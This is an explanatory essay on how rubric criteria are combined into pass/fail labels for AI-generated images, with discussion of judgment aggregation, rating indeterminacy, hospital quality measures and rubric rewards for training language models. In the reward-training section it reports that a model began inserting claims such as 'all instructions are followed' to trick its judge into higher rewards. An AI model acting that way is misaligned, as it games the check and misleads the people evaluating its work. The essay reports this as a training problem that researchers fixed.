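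The automatic check passed 44.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, and people passed 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, the check passed 75.4% and people passed 93.1%, so the check rejected many pictures that people accepted.

This gap is in the same direction as most of the workshop mismatches, but it has a different cause. The detector was trained on older photographs and often failed to recognise objects in newer generators' pictures. In one example, it misidentified a dining table as a bench. Because the check was wrong about individual criteria, the gap doesn't show that people forgive real faults.

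It does show that agreement with people's verdicts can fall even when the prompts and the scoring software stay the same. The 85% agreement in the workshops was mostly on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3, many of them badly wrong. A newer generator may produce pictures with a single subtle fault, which are the ones a strict rubric and a person are most likely to disagree on.

Johnson and colleagues' workshop data could help show which faults people forgive. The researchers recorded participants' verdicts and scored every criterion for each of the 84 images, but they published only summary rates for each object. With the full data, someone could check how many criteria were missed by the 11 pictures that the majority accepted and the rubrics rejected, and whether those pictures tended to miss the same ones. They could also test a looser rule that allowed one miss. That rule would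 match the majority better only if it passed more of those 11 pictures than of the 58 that both the majority and the rubrics rejected.

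## What happens to disagreement among people?

People often disagree about the same image, so a label that matches the majority verdict may match only some people's judgements. In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants gave conflicting verdicts on about a third of the images. The final labels don't record this disagreement, because it was lost when the researchers chose the criteria, when they replaced each image's verdicts with a majority label, and when a single person scored the new images.

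### Features that participants disagreed about

Participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape, often a sign that the user is deafblind, appropriately represented a guide cane. Six of the 15 canes described in the study's appendix have this tape. The researchers left red tape out of the rubric.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, leaving a feature out of the rubric favours the more permissive side, because a picture can fail only on a criterion that the rubric contains. With no criterion about tape, a red-banded cane passes if everything else is right, as the participants who accept the tape would want. If others had insisted that a cane must have red tape, they would have been overruled too, because a cane without it could also pass.

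The same dispute can also affect another criterion. The rubric forbids decorative stripes, and the study's descriptions of two canes include red bands "arranged like stripes". The scorer has to decide whether those bands are decoration, a question the participants left open.

Keeping only the features people agree on is sensible when a picture can fail on any single criterion, because a contested criterion would give one side a veto. But the researchers call this choice value-laden and warn that it "runs the risk of replicating dominant or hegemonic views".

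The risk is clearest for a minority within a community. If deafblind participants considered a feature essential and everyone else thought it unimportant, the feature would be contested and couldn't become a criterion, so pictures that got it wrong could still pass. This example is hypothetical, because Johnson and colleagues don't report who took which side on red tape. The workshops were small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so a view that looked marginal in a workshop might be common outside it.

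### What the majority label covers up

An image is contested if the people who judged it gave different whole-image verdicts. Johnson and colleagues published the share of contested images for each object, which gives these approximate counts:

| Object | Images | Contested images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Braille notetaker | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Pallanguzhi | 16 | 10 | 63% |
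| Mridangam | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Kasavu saree | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Chundan Vallam | 16 | 2 | 13% |

A majority label treats a picture that three of four people accept exactly like one that all four accept. Four people took part in the workshop on the Pallanguzhi board game, so if each of them rated every board, there were 64 verdicts. On each of the ten contested boards, either label would contradict at least one person, so no set of labels could agree with more than 54 of the 64 verdicts (84%), however good the rubric. Johnson and colleagues write more generally that perfect alignment with participants is "neither achievable nor necessarily desirable".

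The shares aren't strictly comparable between objects, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who dissents. If each person independently accepts a picture with probability 0.9, a group of four will split on 34% of pictures and a group of seven on 52%. Seven blind or low-vision participants discussed canes. The group that discussed Pallanguzhi was one of the smallest, though, so group size can't explain its high figure.

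The Indian figures may also be too low, because the researchers seem to have merged "needs improvement" with "can be shown" before counting disagreements. If so, two people who gave different answers from that pair were counted as agreeing.

### Two places to hold a vote

A researcher who wanted the label to reflect several people's judgements could ask each of them about every criterion and take a vote. The result can depend on whether the vote comes before or after the criteria are combined. Suppose three people judge a picture of a cane on two criteria, and each person passes the picture only if it meets both.

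| | Handle is acceptable | Tip is present | Picture passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chitra | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each criterion has a majority who find it met, but a majority still rejects the picture, even though everyone's judgements are consistent. Ben and Chitra reject it for different reasons, and each is outvoted on that reason.

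The problem is best known from courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. The judges' answers can split as in the table. Kornhauser and Sager's case became known as the doctrinal paradox, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the "discursive dilemma". The mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed something similar in 1837.

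With more criteria, the conflict can be more extreme. If three people judge a picture on three criteria and each objects to a different one, the picture passes every criterion by two votes to one, but all three people reject it.

Longer rubrics also make the conflict more common. Suppose three people judge the cane's seven criteria, each person accepts each criterion with probability 0.9, and all the judgements are independent. A majority vote on each criterion would pass 82% of pictures, while a majority vote on the overall verdicts would pass 47%.

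### Which vote is better?

*Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) gives the case for each method. Voting on the verdict respects the judges' final views, while voting on each issue gives the court a rationale for its decision. If a company takes a majority vote on each criterion for an image, it may publish a picture that two of the three people it asked would reject. If it takes a majority vote on the verdict, it may reject a picture without being able to tell the developer what to fix, because no single objection has majority support.

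Whether to take a vote on each criterion depends partly on why people disagree. Whether a row of dots forms valid braille cells has a right answer, so if people disagree, at least one of them is mistaken, and a vote can keep the mistake out of the label. But whether a pattern is too decorative may have no right answer. A vote then overrules some people's standards, and combining several such votes can produce a label that hardly anyone supports.

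Voting on criteria also gives more power to whoever writes the rubric. Merging two criteria into one never changes a single scorer's all-or-nothing label, but it can change a group's. If the rubric in the table had one criterion, "the handle is acceptable and a tip is present", Ben and Chitra would both answer no, and the picture would fail. Splitting a criterion can only make the group's label more lenient. The Mridangam criterion that combines several requirements about the drum's shape would therefore be harder to pass in a group vote than the same requirements listed separately.

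Participants can also change the label by misreporting a judgement. Ben objects only to the missing tip, but he can get the picture rejected by saying that the handle is wrong as well. The handle then fails by two votes to one. Ben gets the label he wanted, but the published score for handles is misleading.

### What the impossibility results show

It is natural to look for a better rule that would avoid the conflict. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, explains a theorem that he and Pettit proved in 2002, which rules out any method that meets four conditions:

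- It works for every combination of judgements that individuals could consistently hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.
- It settles each question using only people's answers to that question, and by the same standard for every question.
- It gives everyone equal weight.

The table shows why these conditions conflict for three people and two criteria. Under the last two conditions, the group's judgement on a statement can depend only on how many people support it. Each statement has an opposite, such as "the handle is not acceptable", and the group must accept exactly one of the pair. So when people split two to one, the method must either always adopt the majority's view or always adopt the minority's.

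If the group sides with the two, it accepts the handle and the tip but rejects the picture. If it sides with the one, it rejects the handle and the tip but passes the picture. Both results break the rule that a picture passes exactly when it meets both criteria.

Later theorems show that giving up equal weight doesn't help much. In one that Mongin describes, the group also votes on the rule that connects the separate issues to the verdict. For images, this would mean voting on whether to use an all-or-nothing rule at all. The theorem keeps the first two conditions and also requires the method to settle each question separately, adopt any unanimous answer, and never drop an accepted statement because more people support it. The only method that meets all these conditions is to adopt one person's answers to every question, which the literature calls a dictatorship.

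The labels on the 300 newer images have this form because they follow one researcher's answers for each object. That makes them consistent, but nobody else's reading of a criterion can affect them. The practice was less harsh than the term suggests, because the researchers were trying to apply what participants had told them.

These results show only that any method has to give up at least one of the conditions, not that groups can't reach reasonable decisions. List thinks the most compelling option is to drop the requirement that each question be settled separately. A group can then vote on the criteria and derive the verdict from the results, though the verdict may contradict what most members think of the picture.

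A group can also require more than a simple majority. For a rubric with $n$ criteria, List's general condition implies that support above $n/(n+1)$ is enough to prevent contradictions. For the seven-criterion cane rubric, that means more than seven eighths, which in a group of four or five means everyone. Many questions then go unanswered. If three of four people accept a handle, neither side reaches the threshold.

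The conflict also disappears if an odd number of people can be ordered from strictest to most lenient, so that whenever one person accepts something, everyone more lenient does too. The person in the middle is then on the majority side of every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that person's. The discursive dilemma can arise only when people are strict about different things, as Ben and Chitra are.

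### Voting on criteria is never stricter

The two votes can differ in only one direction. Suppose $N$ people judge a picture, and each passes it only if they find every criterion met. Let $V$ be the number who pass it and $v_i$ the number who find criterion $i$ met. Everyone who passes the picture has found criterion $i$ met, so

$$V \leq v_i \quad \text{for every criterion } i$$

If more than half the group passes the picture, then $V > N/2$. Since $v_i \ge V$ for every criterion, the picture also passes a majority vote on each one. The same inequality, applied to images instead of people, capped the pass rate at the rate for the hardest criterion.

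In 11 of the 13 workshop mismatches between the rubric and the majority verdict, the majority accepted the picture but the picture failed the rubric. The discursive dilemma alone can't explain those 11, because it produces the opposite mismatch. Either participants weren't applying an all-or-nothing rule to these criteria, or the researchers' answers differed from what a vote on each criterion would have produced.

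Participants may have been more lenient than the rule. Suppose all three people in a group agree that a handle is curved, but two would show the picture anyway. The picture fails on the handle by three votes to none, but passes the vote on the overall verdict by two to one. The workshop questions in both countries allowed this leniency.

The researcher may also have been stricter on some criteria than participants would have been. For example, a researcher who has to guess whether a saree is crisp cotton could answer no where most participants would have answered yes. Counting features outside the frame as met would have made the scoring more lenient, but not for visible features that are open to interpretation.

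Participants never voted on the criteria, so it is hard to tell whether they were lenient or the rubric was too strict. A feature could have become a criterion because several people mentioned it and nobody objected, even if most would not have rejected a picture for lacking it. In that case, both explanations describe the same gap between the participants' judgements and the rubric's. To find out more, researchers would have to ask the same people about each criterion and about the picture as a whole.

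The other two mismatches, a cane and a Pallanguzhi board, go in the direction the dilemma predicts. Participants may have objected to different things, without a majority objecting to any one of them. For the cane, red tape is another possible explanation, because someone who considered the tape inappropriate might reject a picture that the rubric had no reason to fail.

### When one person finds two answers reasonable

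A label can be uncertain even without disagreement between people, because a single person may think that yes and no are both defensible answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and studies how it affects the choice of a model judge.

Researchers usually choose a model judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, merging them into a single "gold" label, and measuring how often each candidate judge matches it. Raters normally have to pick one answer, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They can instead be allowed to select every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and "both".

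Making people choose between yes and no can make very different situations look the same. Suppose 100 people judge two pictures, and when those who find both answers reasonable have to choose, 80% of them say yes.

| | Only yes is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Say yes under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 20 | 60 | 20 | 68 |
| Second picture | 68 | 0 | 32 | 68 |

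Both pictures get 68 "yes" answers and the same majority label. But 80 people consider "no" a reasonable answer for the first picture, compared with 32 for the second. If a model judge answers "no" to both, the usual method counts both answers as equal errors.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), sets out where variation in human ratings comes from. Some reflects real differences in how people interpret the task, some comes from lapses in attention, and some comes from forcing people to choose. The framework expresses this as

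$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

$\theta$ gives the share of people who would hold each response set after careful thought, $E$ describes how lapses change those sets, and $F$ describes how people choose one answer from a set. $O$ is the resulting distribution of forced-choice answers. In the first picture, with no lapses, the share of yes answers is $1 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.60 + 0 \times 0.20 = 0.68$. Researchers who see only the 0.68 can't infer the response sets unless they know how people choose when both answers seem reasonable.

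If people tend to say yes in open cases and a candidate judge model tends to say no, the model will score badly even if it does well on the clear cases. Another candidate may score better because it also tends to say yes in open cases, even if it makes worse mistakes on the clear ones.

The framework also measures how well a judge performs the tasks it would later be used for. These include filtering, where the judge should allow and block the same items as people would, and estimating how common a property is, such as toxic language. Both tasks require a cut-off, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision. For example, a comment might count as toxic if at least half of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer.

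In the earlier version, five commercial language models judged the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method did 34% worse than the one selected by taking indeterminacy into account. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the gap is up to 31%, so the typical loss from using forced choice is smaller. Still, the results show that researchers can pick the wrong judge if they rely on high agreement with a majority label.

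Rating indeterminacy may explain some of GPT-4o's apparent errors on the cultural objects. For example, both answers may often be defensible when the question is about the material of a drum's head. Indeterminacy doesn't explain the errors on braille, because the criterion states how the dots must be arranged.

An all-or-nothing rule can accommodate response sets, but the label then needs a third value, "open". A picture passes if yes is the only reasonable answer on every criterion, and it fails if no is the only reasonable answer on any of them. Otherwise its label is open. Open labels could be common with a long rubric. If each of seven criteria independently has a 5% chance that both yes and no are reasonable, and is otherwise clearly met, about 30% of pictures will have an open label.

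### Ways to preserve disagreement

The simplest remedy is to publish each picture's label with the number of people who accepted the picture. A company could then treat a picture that all four participants accepted differently from one that split them three to one. It would still need a cut-off, but it could choose one to suit the use, such as a stricter one for a national advertisement than for a private slide deck.

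Such counts are imprecise when groups are small. If three people out of four accept a picture, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider community who would accept it runs from about 19% to 99%. Even this wide range assumes a random sample, which the workshops didn't have. A count also doesn't show who dissented. An objection from the only deafblind person in a group may deserve more attention than its share of the vote suggests.

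Researchers could do something similar for contested features. A scorer could record whether each cane has red tape without counting it toward the label. Anyone who thought the tape mattered could then recalculate the pass rate by their own standard. This would take little extra work, and researchers would avoid settling the dispute by leaving the tape out of the record.

Response sets take more effort because participants have to consider whether each answer is reasonable instead of giving their first choice. But they distinguish a group in which everyone is unsure from one in which half say only yes and half say only no. Clearer wording or a better picture might help the first group, but is unlikely to settle the second group's disagreement. The "needs improvement" option in the Indian workshops came close to this approach, but the majority labels don't preserve it.

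Separate rubrics work well when disagreements follow a clear division between groups. Johnson and colleagues treat their rubrics as specific to the communities that helped write them, and note that a cane rubric from Tanzania might differ from the UK one. Within the UK, one rubric could describe the canes that deafblind people use and another could describe plain white canes.

However, a prompt for "a photo of a guide cane" doesn't indicate which group's rubric applies. If a picture had to satisfy both groups' rubrics, and one required red bands while the other forbade them, every picture would fail. If satisfying either were enough, each group would have to accept pictures that its own rubric rejects. Smaller groups also give researchers fewer people to consult for each rubric, and members of a group may still disagree.

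Deliberation, in which people discuss their reasons before deciding, may resolve disagreements that come from missing information. Someone who sees red tape as a mistake might change their mind after learning what it signals. List also says discussion could lead people to see an issue along a single dimension, such as strict to lenient, so that majority votes become consistent even though people still disagree. Whether this happens depends on the group, and he treats it as an empirical question.

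The Indian workshops encouraged people who disagreed to understand each other's views and see whether they could agree, but didn't require agreement. That was probably wise, because a group under pressure to agree may adopt the view of its most confident members. We can't tell from the study how well discussion worked, because participants gave their ratings before it began.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that future work explore deliberation, as well as measurements that allow more than one correct answer. They also point to a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, *Validating and Refining Generative AI Evaluations via Stakeholder Engagement*, in which community members repeatedly check and refine a definition of cultural erasure. Repeated consultation would let participants object to a criterion, or to the lack of one, before anyone uses the rubric to score images.

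Qadri, Diaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that scores and labels alone can't measure cultural representation. They call for "thick" evaluations, which use qualitative methods to study how people interpret images of their own cultures, alongside "thin" ones that produce numbers. A thick evaluation of guide canes could record why some participants accepted red tape and others didn't, without having to decide between them. But it would also need people to interpret each new set of pictures, and Johnson and colleagues hoped to reduce that work by using a rubric and a model judge.

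## When is it right to require every criterion?

The best argument for an all-or-nothing rule is that strength elsewhere can't make up for missing an indispensable criterion. For example, a braille notetaker whose dots form no letters is useless to a blind reader, however good its keyboard is. Under partial credit, a picture of a notetaker that met every criterion except the one for braille would score 8/9, which makes the failure look minor.

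Health care researchers face a similar choice when they combine several measures of a patient's treatment into one score. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) reviews 145 studies that did this. It describes requiring every criterion, known in medicine as all-or-none scoring, as especially suitable when the steps of a treatment interact, or when completing only some of them doesn't achieve the desired result.

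### What the argument needs

The argument has to hold for every criterion in the rubric. Each one has to meet four conditions:

- it is necessary, so an item without it is unacceptable whatever its other merits;
- it applies to the item;
- the scorer can observe it;
- scorers can judge it reliably.

Criteria from Johnson and colleagues' rubrics do very differently on this test.

| Criterion | Necessary? | Applicable? | Observable? | Reliably judged? |
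|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid braille cells on a notetaker | Yes, nobody can read the device without them | Yes, if the braille is in view | Yes, in a sharp picture | By people who know braille, probably; by GPT-4o, no |
| Pallanguzhi board made of teakwood | For the community to decide | Yes | No, only colour and grain | No, scorers have to guess |
| Mridangam body made of jackwood | For the community to decide | Yes | No, only colour and grain | No, scorers have to guess |
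| Oarsmen sitting in pairs on a Chundan Vallam | For the community to decide | Only if the picture shows a crew | Yes, if the crew is large enough to make out | Probably |

Teakwood isn't necessary in the way that valid braille is, because people could play the same game on a board made of another wood. But Johnson and colleagues treat a cultural representation as an expression of how people want their community to appear, not as something with a definitive right answer. On that view, players from Tamil Nadu can make teakwood necessary by insisting on it. A scorer still couldn't see whether the wood is teak and would have to guess. A criterion that described how the wood should look would remove the guess and keep what the players care about.

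People may also call a feature essential in discussion and then accept a picture without it, so it is harder to confirm that a feature is necessary than to claim that it is. In the workshops, majorities accepted some pictures that failed the rubrics, though the lenient counting of answers may partly explain this.

If a criterion is necessary but hard to judge, including it can create more wrong labels than it prevents. Take the images that meet every other criterion, and let $q$ be the share of them that violate this one. Suppose the judge catches a share $c$ of the violations and wrongly rejects a share $w$ of the images that meet the criterion. If the judge gets everything else right, adding the criterion reduces the number of wrong labels only when

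$$q\,c > (1-q)\,w$$

GPT Image-1 made four correct notetakers and six with invalid braille. Suppose the six had no other fault. The published rates imply that GPT-4o caught about 35% of invalid braille and rejected about 25% of valid braille. Including the braille criterion would therefore correct about two of the ten labels and make one wrong, so it is worth keeping even with this poor judge. Now suppose that one in ten otherwise correct boards is not teakwood, and that a scorer guessing from the surface catches half of those but rejects 20% of the rest. Including the teakwood criterion would correct 5% of the labels and make 18% wrong.

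This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally. If showing a wrong picture does much more harm than discarding a good one, a less reliable criterion may still be worth including.

### Raising the bar in health care

A second argument for requiring every criterion is that people may settle for partial success if it earns credit. Doctors and health researchers have debated this for twenty years. In medicine, an all-or-none measure counts a patient as properly treated only if they received every treatment that guidelines recommend for them. The usual alternative is an opportunity score, which is the number of treatments given divided by the number due, or the pooled fraction of criteria met.

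Nolan and Berwick (2006) argued for the strict measure in "All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance", published in the medical journal JAMA. According to the summary in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Author in the Room* (2018), one of their points is that the measure comes closer to what patients are likely to want. A patient who needs six treatments wants all six, however well the hospital does on average.

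All-or-nothing scoring can reveal gaps in care that an opportunity score hides. A hospital that gives each of six needed treatments to 95% of its patients gets an opportunity score of 95%. But if the misses are independent, more than a quarter of its patients miss at least one treatment.

Nolan and Berwick answered their critics in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006). They argued that bundling measures together makes flaws in a system easier to see and shifts responsibility from individual doctors and nurses to the organisations that should support them. They wrote that "trying harder is not the answer" and wanted bundling to encourage hospitals to redesign how they work, for instance so that nobody has to remember each prescription separately.

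Even where requiring every criterion is right, the measure may not rank hospitals or clinics fairly. Reeves, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality*, applied five scoring methods to the same records from British family doctors. In one set of 1,178 patients, 16 practices and 23 conditions, six practices moved between the top and bottom quarters depending on the method. The methods agreed better on a second set, with 3,285 patients and 60 practices but only three chronic conditions. A likely reason is that the number of treatments due varies more between patients when a set covers many conditions, so the all-or-nothing measure penalises practices whose patients need more care.

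*An evaluation of composite indicators of hospital acute myocardial infarction care* (Simms, Batin and colleagues, 2013) covers 199 hospitals and the 136,392 heart attack patients they discharged alive in 2008 and 2009. Its scores are based on five kinds of drug and enrolment in cardiac rehabilitation. The median hospital scored 95.0% on the opportunity score and 80.9% on the all-or-none score, and the choice of method changed the hospitals' ranks.

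Another use Kara and colleagues give for all-or-none scoring is to separate providers when nearly all of them do well on each treatment. The strict score's wider spread seems to support this use, but a wider spread isn't necessarily more informative. The middle half of hospitals covered 11.8 percentage points on the strict score, compared with 3.5 on the opportunity score. Yet only 37.7% of hospitals fell clearly outside the range expected around the national median on the strict score, compared with 52.2% on the opportunity score. A pass or fail varies more from patient to patient than a fraction does, so chance accounts for more of the strict score's spread. The strict score also had fewer usable cases.

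Simms and colleagues concluded that the all-or-none score performed worst of the three they tested, partly because it had no significant association with deaths within 30 days. But Eapen, Fonarow and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care*, found almost no difference between the all-or-none score and the opportunity score across 334 American hospitals and 194,245 heart attack patients. The hospital rankings from the two scores had a correlation of 0.93. The opportunity score had a correlation of −0.25 with 30-day death rates and the all-or-none score −0.24, so each accounts for only about 6% of the variation in death rates. Neither score was related to readmissions.

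The two results may be compatible, because changing the scoring method is less likely to reorder hospitals whose scores are far apart. The middle half of the American hospitals spanned 7.6 points on the opportunity score, about twice the range in Simms and colleagues' study.

None of these three studies tests the incentive argument. They rescored records of care that doctors had already given, so they can't show what those doctors would have done if a different score had been at stake.

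The medical measures meet one condition of the necessity argument better than the image rubrics do. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a study of British heart attack care, leaves a treatment off a patient's list if it is unsuitable or the patient declines it. The European indicators it applies call for both an opportunity score and an all-or-none score, so that a hospital's near misses remain visible.

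Showing that every criterion is necessary is harder. A heart attack patient who gets aspirin but no place in a rehabilitation programme still benefits from the aspirin. Lists of criteria can also grow, and each addition has to be shown to be necessary too. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2377* describes an American measure of "defect free care" for heart attacks that has eleven components.

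### Who feels the incentive

Suppose misses are independent, so the pass rate $P$ under the strict rule is the product of the rates $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ for the separate criteria. Raising $p_i$ by a small amount raises the pass rate by $P/p_i$ times that amount, and raises the average fraction of criteria met by $1/n$ times that amount. The strict rule therefore gives a stronger incentive than partial credit to improve criterion $i$ when $P/p_i$ is greater than $1/n$.

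The factor $P/p_i$ is largest for the criterion with the lowest rate. An all-or-nothing rule therefore has the advantage of directing effort to the weakest criterion, whereas someone can raise the fraction met just as well by improving the easiest one. But the factor also shrinks as the pass rate falls, and it equals $p^{n-1}$ if every criterion has the same rate $p$. The table shows how much one percentage point on one criterion adds to each score.

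| Current rate on each criterion | Gain in pass rate, 6 criteria | Gain in pass rate, 19 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 points | 0.40 points |
| 80% | 0.33 points | 0.02 points |
| 70% | 0.17 points | 0.002 points |
| 50% | 0.03 points | 0.000004 points |
| *Gain in fraction met, at any rate* | *0.17 points* | *0.05 points* |

With six criteria, a hospital at 95% on each gains more than four times as much from an improvement under the strict rule as under partial credit. A hospital at 50% on each gains less than a fifth as much under the strict rule as under partial credit. With 19 criteria, a hospital gains more under the strict rule only if it is above about 85% on each.

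The rule therefore gives those who are already nearly perfect the strongest incentive to improve. In a study of diabetes care, Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) similarly note that researchers often use the all-or-none method to measure excellent care, while a weighted average also lets them identify the poorest performers.

### Rewards for training language models

Developers of language models can test the incentive argument by training the same model under different aggregation rules and comparing the results. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge checks each answer against the rubric, and the aggregation rule turns the judgements on each answer into a reward. The training algorithm then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

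He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rewards this way at Meta. They trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick model with a reward given only for meeting every criterion, a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met, or an equal mixture of the two. They tested the results on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations, with prompts and rubrics written by people. The conversations test complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and instructions in the system prompt, which a developer sets in advance. The scores are the percentages of answers that met every criterion.

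| Reward | Single requests | Carried-over instructions | System prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best overall. He and colleagues suggest that it made the model aim to satisfy every criterion instead of a subset.

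Training on the fraction of criteria met produced by far the best score on carried-over instructions, but it left the model 11 points worse on single requests than before training. The overall score for the mixture looks wrong. In the other rows, the overall score is the average of the three category scores, but for the mixture that average is 52.8, not the reported 55.7. If the category scores are right, the mixture came last instead of second.

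The benchmark also favours the winner, because it scores answers by the same all-or-nothing rule used as the reward. He et al. note this match. A model that learned to meet more criteria, but didn't meet all of them on more answers, would score no higher on this benchmark.

*Rubrics to Tokens* helps with this problem because it reports both kinds of score. It describes training three smaller models under each rule and testing them on four benchmarks. All-or-nothing training gave the higher score in 15 of 21 comparisons. Nine of the 21 measured the share of individual instructions or criteria that the models followed, and all-or-nothing training still scored higher in six of them, so its advantage isn't only a product of strict benchmarks. Many of the margins were under one point, though, and some of the largest came from a Llama model whose training became unstable when its reward was the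 fraction of criteria met.

The paper attributes that instability to ambiguous rewards: answers that meet different criteria can get the same fractional score, so the reward doesn't show the model which part of an answer to repeat.

A strict reward can also make cheating less worthwhile. In early training runs, a model trained by He and colleagues began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer that fails either one earns nothing, whereas if the reward were the share of criteria met and the rubric had eight others, failing one would lose only a tenth of the full reward.

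### Tasks too hard for a strict reward

Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of the benchmark before this training. A weaker model, or one trained with a longer rubric, almost never earns the reward, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Researchers call this problem reward sparsity.

The cause is easy to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm. It compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

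$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if they all pass. With a pass rate of $P$ and $G$ independent answers, the chance that a group contains both passes and fails is

$$1 - P^G - (1-P)^G$$

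When a model is trained by comparing eight answers to the same prompt, the chance that they include both a pass and a fail is 99% if the model passes half the time, but only 8% if it passes one time in a hundred. A group whose answers all get the same label provides no training signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that, under a rarely earned reward, the vast majority of the computing spent on generating answers went to such groups.

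Partial credit avoids most such ties. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used the fraction of criteria met as the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. Before training, the model met 57.9% of criteria on similar tasks kept out of training. On a task with 19 criteria, the median, it would meet all of them about three times in 100,000 attempts if its misses were independent. The figure would be higher if misses clustered in the same attempts, but a strict reward would probably still have taught the model very little. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the public version of the benchmark in June 2026, passed only 40.4% of tasks.

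After training, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of criteria. The rate at which it met every criterion also rose on benchmarks outside the training data, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. A model can therefore get better at meeting every criterion without a reward that requires it.

The researchers trained the model only once, without a second version that used an all-or-nothing reward, so they can't show that partial credit was better. They work for Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written training data, and have an interest in finding that such data works. They present AdvancedIF as an independent test with different rubric authors, but He and colleagues hired Surge to produce its prompts and rubrics. The gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence that the skill carries over.

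Mehta and colleagues warn that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers, especially when a rubric splits one meaningful requirement into fragments. They advise writing each criterion as "the smallest meaningful unit". In effect, each criterion is then all-or-nothing, and an answer earns partial credit only by meeting some of the criteria. The Mridangam criterion that describes the drum's whole shape works the same way.

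*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes training a model to rewrite search queries. A graded reward based only on the search results rewarded the model often enough for training to continue, but the rewritten queries did no better than the originals. Adding criteria written with experts improved the results on all four measures.

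Researchers can also keep the strict reward and add more detailed feedback. The method in *Rubrics to Tokens* works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces:

1. A second model estimates how relevant each token is to each criterion.
2. Relevant tokens get a positive score if the answer meets the criterion and a negative one if it doesn't.
3. The method standardises these scores within the answer, averages them over all the criteria, and adds half of the result to the usual $A_i$.

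If an answer contains a forbidden word, most of the penalty falls on that word and its neighbours, so the model can learn something even when every answer to a prompt fails. This method did better than the plain all-or-nothing reward in nearly every comparison, and needed 8.5% more computing.

A model can sometimes learn a hard task without partial credit. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) describes training models to put the pieces of a long document back in order. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as partial credit for one Llama model, but much worse for a Qwen model. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used partial credit, partly to avoid sparse rewards, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2% on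 500 test examples.

The experiments fit the calculation for hospitals. A strict reward works well for a model that already succeeds fairly often, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met is safer for one that rarely succeeds. Before training, a developer can measure the starting model's pass rate on the training prompts to see which case applies.

### Easy to explain and act on

Simplicity is another reason to choose the rule, and Johnson and colleagues cited it. A reader can understand "four in five patients received every recommended treatment" without further explanation. A company with a folder of generated pictures can publish those that pass and discard the rest.

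But this is mostly an argument for making a yes-or-no decision, and any score with a cut-off can produce one. The "70% standard", one of the methods that Reeves and colleagues tested, gives a pass if a patient received at least 70% of the care that was due, which makes it just as binary as the all-or-none measure.

Requiring every criterion avoids an argument about weights. If each criterion has a positive weight and the weights add up to 1, an item scores 1 only when it meets every criterion, whatever the weights are. At any lower cut-off, the weights can change which items pass, so someone has to defend both the weights and the cut-off. Under the strict rule, only the list of criteria needs defending, but this is harder than it looks because each criterion added can fail an item by itself.

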